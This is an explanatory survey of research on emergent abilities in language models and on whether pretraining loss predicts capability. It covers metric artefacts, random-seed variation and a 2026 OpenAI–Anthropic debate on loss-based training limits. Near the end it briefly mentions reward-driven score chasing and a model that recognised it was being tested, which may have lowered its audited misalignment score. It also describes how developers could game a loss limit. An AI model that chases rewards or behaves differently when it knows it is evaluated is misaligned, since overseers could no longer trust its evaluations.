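Average accuracy across benchmarks can be predictable even when accuracy on the individual benchmarks is not. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary models' accuracy dipped at least once as compute increased on four of the eight benchmarks they kept (PIQA, RACE, Social IQa and OpenBookQA). The dips were all under one point, and the average rose at every step, from 36.5% to 37.6%, 40.5%, 41.8% and 44.5%. With a diffusion model, which works on the whole text at once, even the average fell once, from 36.3% to 35.9%.

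Krajewski and colleagues argue that performance generally follows smooth trends, given a fixed mix of training data and enough compute for the task. But they accept that these trends can jump or reverse on composite benchmarks such as BIG-bench.

This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. But if a developer keeps the same training recipe, the probabilities of wrong answers may also change in a regular way on average, and a curve fitted directly to the scores would include their effect.

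A smooth average can hide a large change in a single ability, including a dangerous one. If the score on one of 17 tasks falls by 17 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only one point.

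## Does emergence depend on the chosen axis?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A forecaster who extended the small models' flat scores would miss the rise. Their survey gives a threshold for each ability, meaning the scale of the model at which it appeared. These are some of them:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute |
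|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
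| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The thresholds depend on training and prompting as well as the ability. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps helped them add eight-digit numbers at 40 million parameters, with about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3.

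Wei and colleagues warn that the thresholds they report for emergence are not fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM had used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA, so better data or a better architecture may explain the result. Whether the three models are ranked by parameters or by compute, the smallest has the ability and the larger two lack it, so the definition of emergence makes sense only within a family of similar models.

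For MMLU, the table gives Gopher and Chinchilla the same threshold in compute, but Gopher's threshold in parameters is four times as high. This is weak evidence that the ability depends on compute rather than size, because the two rows cover different sets of topics. The compute figures also match less well than they seem to, since the 6ND rule gives Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. There are also more serious problems that involve both axes.

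### Exact-match scores turn steady gains into jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric on the vertical axis. Exact match, for example, gives no credit unless every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

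| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by two each time. These figures assume that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers aren't, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

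It also suggests that the rise is predictable. The loss on a token is −log p, so the negative logarithm of the exact-match score is ten times the loss per token. If loss follows a power law in scale, so does this quantity, and OpenAI fitted this kind of formula for GPT-4. However, it is difficult to measure the small models precisely enough. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test with 100 questions, but would get about ten right out of 10,000.

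Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. They rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. Performance then improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, still scored by exact match, and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

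"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined a hand-made list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench and found that over 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This figure doesn't show how many of the jumps would disappear under another metric. Both metrics are standard for short answers and multiple-choice questions, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many smoothly improving tasks use them too.

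Schaeffer and colleagues gave a more direct demonstration by creating a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the curve stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. In the paper, he and his coauthors conclude more cautiously that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they do not rule out real ones.

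### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that exact match can hide gradual progress, but noted that three tasks with written answers also jumped under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. This is weak evidence, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that these metrics also change sharply with the rate of token errors. A better objection is that scores jump on many classification tasks, where the model only chooses among given answers.

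Schaeffer and colleagues count multiple-choice accuracy as a discontinuous metric, because the score on a question flips from 0 to 1 when the right answer becomes the model's top choice. But a benchmark score averages over many questions, so if the 14,042 questions in MMLU flipped at widely different scales, the average would rise gradually. A jump in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same scale, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

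On some BIG-bench tasks, the jumps in LaMDA's accuracy did disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which compares a model's probabilities with the ideal ones. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out a problem with this metric. A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Take two models that know nothing about a set of four-option questions:

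| Model | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others | 1.02 | 25% |
| Puts 25% on every option | 0.75 | 25% |

The second model is only less overconfident. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, the Brier score on MMLU improved early, but was no better than 0.75 until accuracy began to rise. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar effect in three multiple-choice tasks. As small models grew, their loss fell on wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Some of the hidden progress in small models may therefore be better calibration rather than more knowledge.

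The probability of the right answer doesn't have this flaw, since it is 25% for both models in the table. Du and colleagues found that this probability also stayed flat and then rose, both on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA under a probability-based metric in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Wu and Lo used a Brier score that groups all the wrong answers together, and found a sharp rise on MMLU and arithmetic but a smooth one on questions in Persian. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

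Forecasters also can't always use a smooth metric to predict when the useful one will rise. For exact match, the formula p¹⁰ connects the two. Multiple-choice accuracy has no such formula because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024. Wei and colleagues saw loss improve before scores did, but they couldn't use it to predict where scores would start to rise. The abrupt metric is also often the one people care about, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

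### Few models on a long axis

The horizontal axis can exaggerate a jump when there are few large models. In the data that Wei and colleagues used, neither the Gopher nor the Chinchilla family has a model between 7.1 billion parameters and its largest size.

| Family and measure | Largest model at chance on MMLU | Next model, well above chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, parameters | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 |
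| Chinchilla, parameters | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| Gopher, compute | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 43 |
| Chinchilla, compute | 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 66 |

Each threshold could be anywhere in its gap. If scores in both families started to rise at 20 billion parameters, the table would look the same. The fourfold difference between the published thresholds may therefore reflect only the sizes DeepMind chose to train, and the agreement on compute is just as uncertain.

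The logarithmic scale also affects how sudden a rise looks. The Gopher models that score at chance have between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters. On an axis from 417 million to 280 billion, this flat stretch takes up 44% of the length if the scale is logarithmic, but only 2% if it is linear. Changing the scale can't affect whether an ability meets Wei and colleagues' definition, because the models stay in the same order, but switching from parameters to compute can, because the order may change.

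Numerical measures of emergence also depend on how the tested models are spaced in size. Schaeffer and colleagues used one from BIG-bench, which divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared change). If four models score 25%, 26%, 27% and 60%, the total change is 35 points, the typical change is 1 point, and the result is 35. If two models of intermediate size are added and score 38% and 49%, the typical change rises to 11 points and the result falls to about 3, even though the original four scores are the same.

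### The same scores plotted against loss

Du and colleagues plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves.

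On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then rose gradually rather than jumping. The threshold on these four therefore still appears when scores are plotted against loss.

Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A fixed threshold in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters or a fixed amount of compute. As an illustration, assume that an ability appears at a loss of 2.0. The Hoffmann formula then gives these thresholds:

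| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 67 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1.4 trillion | 10 billion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 15 trillion | 3.5 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The threshold varies 19-fold in parameters and about fourfold in compute, although the ability always appears at the same loss.

This could explain the MMLU results for Gopher and Chinchilla. The formula gives a loss of 2.10 for the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model and 2.13 for the Chinchilla model of the same size. It gives 1.97 for the largest Gopher model and 1.92 for the largest Chinchilla model. With any threshold between 1.97 and 2.10, both small models would score at chance and both large ones above chance. The threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found isn't comparable, because they measured loss on different text with a different tokenizer. Wei and colleagues also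 plotted these MMLU scores against perplexity, but the curves looked much like those for compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these families.

The bend in the four benchmarks may have more than one cause. On MMLU and C-Eval, models may first have to learn the multiple-choice format, which held back the small models in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder. GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, requires several steps of reasoning and gives credit only for the final answer, so the argument about exact match applies to it. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval.

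### Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling curves have only one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

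At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer numbers and others mostly failing. As the models got larger, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen, with successful runs scoring 90% and failed ones 5%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
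|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Small | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% or 90% | 47.5% |
| Large | 70% | 90% | 64.5% |
| Largest | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

A developer who trained one model of each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the four steps, and a 41% chance of seeing the ability appear and then disappear in a larger model. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and sudden curves on the same task, depending on the seed.

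The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its highest loss on any single token, a measure that changes continuously, so they were not a product of exact match. There was also a true threshold at which successful runs suddenly appeared: three layers in one series of models, and two attention heads per layer in another. Models with a single layer failed however wide they were. The threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. It can't be identified from a parameter count, because making a model wider and making it deeper both add parameters.

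Pretraining a large model 80 times would be too expensive, so for their MMLU experiment Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not relearned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. Loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, but ordinary pretraining loss did not. These runs are only indirect evidence about how much full pretraining runs vary, because they all started from the same pretrained model and differed mainly in whether they relearned the format.

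### Predicting the jump in advance

Snell and colleagues tried to predict where scores will start to rise while all the available models are still at chance. Their method relies on the discovery that fine-tuning on a task makes the bend appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples move it further. They describe performance by a flat line followed by a rising one:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

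L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at the bend. They assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k(log n)^a + c.

Fitting the constants to many fine-tuned models, then setting n to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, gives the predicted bend for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true bend. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed.

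| Benchmark | Compute at the bend, relative to the strongest model used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The standard for success was generous because it allowed an error of 0.1 nats. According to the Hoffmann formula, a compute-optimal model trained with 10²² FLOP would need about six times as much compute to lower its loss by that amount. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the distance it predicted ahead. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats when the fit used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, but on GSM8K one prediction failed between two successful ones.

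Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the difficult programming problems in APPS. All three Llama 2 models they tested solved fewer than 0.2% of them. From fine-tuning results, they estimated that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) if Meta kept scaling on the same data, but they had no model that large to check the estimate. OpenAI extrapolated much further in its forecast for GPT-4, but only for problems that its smaller models could already solve occasionally.

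Wu and Lo extend separate curves for easy and hard questions. Their method needs no fine-tuning, but so far it works only on multiple-choice tests, and they had to see the full curve to locate the start of the rise. On arithmetic, an ordinary sigmoid also gave a reasonable forecast and missed only the acceleration. Snell and colleagues provide better evidence that prediction is possible, though only over a short distance.

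### What is settled and what depends on the definition

Both sides accept that exact-match scoring can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. The experiments show that some bends in the performance curves remain under continuous metrics, so the choice of metric can't explain every case. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Schaeffer and colleagues use the word for sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, which is stricter than requiring only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones.

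| Definition | Four-digit addition in GPT-3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes on a short test; no on a long one, where small models sometimes succeed | Yes, within a family |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: sharp and unpredictable change in outputs | No | Doubtful: the bend is real, but Snell and colleagues predicted it a short way ahead |
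| Du and colleagues: absent at higher loss, present at lower loss | Not tested | Yes |

Under the first definition, better measurement can show that an ability is not emergent, because one right answer in a thousand shows that a small model has some of it. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on the use. A model that adds correctly once in a thousand attempts is no good as a calculator, but the same success rate could matter for a dangerous task if someone can try thousands of times and check the results.

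Researchers don't know why fine-tuning shifts the bend. It may speed up learning that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. They also don't know how often two pretraining runs at the largest scale would produce models with different abilities if only the seed differed.

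## Is pretraining loss a better predictor than scale?

Pretraining loss measures the result of training, so it reflects the quality of the data and the training method as well as the number of parameters, training tokens and the amount of compute. When Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss, models of three different sizes fell on the same curve.

The Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 1.920 for Chinchilla. Doubling the compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, would lower that to 1.897. A training method that was twice as efficient would lower the loss by the same amount without using more compute. A plot against loss would show this improvement, but a plot against compute would put the old and new models at the same horizontal position. Developers also measure loss directly, whereas outsiders' estimates of a proprietary model's compute can easily be wrong by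 a factor of three.

Forecasters cannot measure a model's loss before it is trained, so they have to predict the loss from scale first. Loss can still be the better predictor of what an existing model can do, and most of the evidence is about existing models.

### Compression and benchmark scores

A language model can compress text with arithmetic coding, which turns the model's probabilities into a code where a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The average code length per token is the model's loss, measured in bits instead of nats, so a model with a lower loss produces a smaller file.

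*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress text better also do better on tasks. The researchers took 31 public models from many organisations and 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, code and mathematics papers), recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They showed every model at most 1,900 tokens at a time, because a longer passage makes the next token easier to guess.

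The models split text into tokens in different ways, so Huang and colleagues measured bits per character instead of loss per token:

bits per character = (loss per token in nats / ln 2) × (tokens / characters).

Average benchmark scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose (correlation −0.93). Scores were typically 3.1 points from the line, not much more than a different prompt can change them. Two mixture-of-experts models fitted the line for programming scores as well as the dense models did. Earlier studies had mostly compared models from a single family, so this was much stronger evidence that loss predicts scores across developers. But Huang and colleagues did not fit the same scores to compute, so their study doesn't directly compare loss with scale.

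The result depends on measuring loss on text that resembles the test. The correlation between loss and MMLU score was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. The relationship was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used loss on web pages to predict mathematics scores, or loss on code to predict general knowledge. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

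The study also excludes the Qwen models from the mathematics fit. These models predicted the benchmark questions suspiciously well, as if they had seen them in training, and they scored above the fitted line. Excluding them is reasonable, but it makes the fit look better than it would for someone who couldn't check for contamination. The study covers only models that have finished pretraining, have had no post-training, and are already reasonably good at the tasks.

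The relationship between bits per character and programming scores may be a curve rather than a straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming test with newer models and found no clear correlation. This was partly because of formatting. On one benchmark, the grading software could extract no code from 136 of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers. After brief extra training on about 5,000 examples, that number fell to one. They trained all their models this way, used a wider range of programming tasks, and found that the logarithm of the average score was linear in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956.

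Under a logarithmic law, equal falls in loss multiply the score by equal factors. If the first fall of 0.1 bits raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next one raises it to 45%. Gadre and colleagues' formula for average error has the same exponential shape. Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result by pointing out that the curve is hard to tell from a line over a short range. They found that individual tasks fitted the curve less well than the average did, and they don't consider the fit accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its loss.

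### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, most of this evidence came from open models, because leading developers kept their losses secret. In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company keeps out of training.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37%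 for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the math model.

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later methods, such as reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. On this view, pretraining loss should remain informative when benchmarks do not. For example, testing GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would be pointless, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time.

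He expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. It also wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at 0.91 or 0.76. His thresholds describe what happened and have not yet been tested as forecasts. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on his Substack, thezvi, accepts that the mathematics results coincided with a lower loss but questions how much of the link is causal, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

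Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

He concedes four weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text.

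### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and focused on the third of these weaknesses. The table combines his losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are on different scales.

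| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

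The main reason is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily to train o1 and o3 to reason. Pretraining loss describes the model before that stage. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are a fairer comparison because neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. The table therefore shows that loss is a poor measure of finished models that have had very different post-training, but loss may still be a good measure of what pretraining contributes.

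Anthropic's more recent models support this reading. 机器之心 gives both figures for four released Claude models and three internal ones, all from June to November 2026:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
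| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The order by loss matches the order by AECI except that the August model scores slightly below Opus 5.5. The correlation is −0.95, about as strong as the one Huang and colleagues found. But Mowshowitz's objection applies here too. Post-training presumably also improved between June and November, and seven models from one company can't show how much of the gain in AECI came from pretraining and how much from post-training.

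### Loss fell faster, but capability did not

If loss were a reliable measure of capability, benchmark scores should rise faster when loss falls faster. OpenAI's data allow a rough test. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis puts the speed-up at between 4 and 10 times and finds no comparable acceleration in ECI.

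Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, each fall of 0.01 in OpenAI's loss corresponded to a gain of about 6 points before February 2026 and about 1 point afterwards. This calculation is crude, because the ECI trend covers all developers and the loss figures cover only OpenAI. But the ratio changed sixfold or sevenfold, which is far too much for a fixed formula to convert loss into ECI.

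The change also runs opposite to Pachocki's long-run prediction that smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability as loss approaches its floor.

Most likely, OpenAI's progress came from different sources in the two periods. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. Pachocki likewise credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI doing some of the research.

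This would explain why the loss curve bends and the ECI curve does not. Reinforcement learning would have raised ECI while loss was flat, and pretraining would have produced a larger share of the gains later. Other explanations are possible. ECI may not measure some of the newest abilities, such as research mathematics. The bend in the loss curve may also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small.

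### How a developer could game a loss limit

Kaplan's second objection is that Goodhart's law would apply if developers agreed to a limit on loss. Under this law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want the loss to look high while the model stayed as capable as before.

Kaplan describes several ways to do this, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of pretraining, a step that normally lowers the final loss. It could add other training objectives, or switch to text diffusion, which does not train the model to predict the next token. It could also let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Reinforcement learning might then recover whatever performance the model had lost.

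This can happen without deliberate cheating. A developer choosing between two equally good training recipes would have a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss, and doing so would cost almost nothing because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Making a model look worse on ECI is harder. The developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice that.

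Kaplan's third objection to a limit is that developers would do much more reinforcement learning on a smaller pretrained model, and might even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores fell with model size across four models from the same generation, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

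The past relationship between loss and capability might therefore not hold under a limit. Every correlation described so far comes from models whose developers were trying to make the loss as low as they could.

### Controlled experiments

The comparisons between commercial models don't settle whether loss fully captures the effects of pretraining itself. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that it need not. They pretrained models on simplified datasets, including text generated from artificial grammars, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and then compared models that had all reached it.

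Models with the same pretraining loss still performed differently on downstream tasks. Liu and colleagues produced these differences by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. Models did better downstream when they were in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters change the loss less. A model with many spare parameters can reach the same predictions in many ways, and some of those are more useful for a new task than others.

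This clearly shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, since large language models train on natural text and stop well short of the minimum loss. The experiments by Du and colleagues, which were closer to ordinary pretraining, found little sign that model size had such an effect.

Training data is a bigger practical problem. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another, or on the answers to a benchmark. The relationship is usually a shifted power law,

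L₂ = E₂ + K(L₁ − E₁)^κ,

where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. They varied model size, training settings, architecture and pretraining data to see which of these moved the curve.

The pretraining data mattered most. Changing it put a model on a different curve, while changing the model's size or training settings mainly moved it along the same curve. Even replacing the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had little effect on the curve.

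Suppose that the floors are 1.7 on web text and 0.5 on the answers to a benchmark, and that κ is 1. Two models both have a loss of 2.0 on web text, but they were trained on different data, so K is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Their losses on the answers are then 0.8 and 1.1, and they will probably get different benchmark scores. For the same reason, the choice of held-out text can reverse the ranking of two training corpora, as Lourie and colleagues found.

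Loss therefore predicts capabilities best when models differ in size, training length or architecture, and worst when they differ in training data. This matters for OpenAI's curve, which uses code as its test text. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data over the years, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text, and the curve would overstate general progress. Pachocki gives a similar reason for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3, saying that their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general capabilities.

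### Comparing losses between developers

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. On Anthropic's curve, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, while OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Comparing these figures directly would put Claude 1 more than three years ahead of everything OpenAI has built.

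The test text matters because some text is easier to predict than other text. Repetitive code has a lower loss than poetry, whichever model reads it. The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Here are two invented models that give exactly the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 225 |
| Total loss over the passage | 225 nats | 225 nats |
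| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bits per character | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Model B looks worse per token only because its tokenizer cuts the passage into fewer, longer pieces. In OpenAI's data, a difference of 0.1 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

This can distort comparisons even within one company. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, uncorrected figures would hide some of the improvement between the two models.

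Measuring loss in bits per character or per byte makes it possible to compare models with different tokenizers, but developers still have to use the same test set. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-out code and got a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described this as in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that laboratories would need bits per byte and new test sets to make such comparisons routine.

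If several developers share a test set, its text can end up in somebody's training data, and a model that has seen the text will predict it far too well. Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters were enough for a stable correlation, so developers could replace the test set regularly with little effort. But each new set would break the continuity of the curve unless they also ran their older models on it. Even when developers use the same test set, a company that trains on more text of that kind will have an advantage that doesn't carry over to other abilities.

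### The unknown floor

The Hoffmann formula estimates the lowest possible loss on its own data at 1.693 nats. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's codebase is unknown, but it must be below 0.732, the loss of the best internal model.

How much a given fall in loss means depends on how far the loss is from its floor. The table shows how much more compute it would take to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. These illustrative figures assume that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute as C^−0.155, the rate the Hoffmann formula implies.

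| Assumed floor | Excess loss at 0.76 | Excess loss at 0.69 | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | about 3 times |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | about 40 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | about 690 times |

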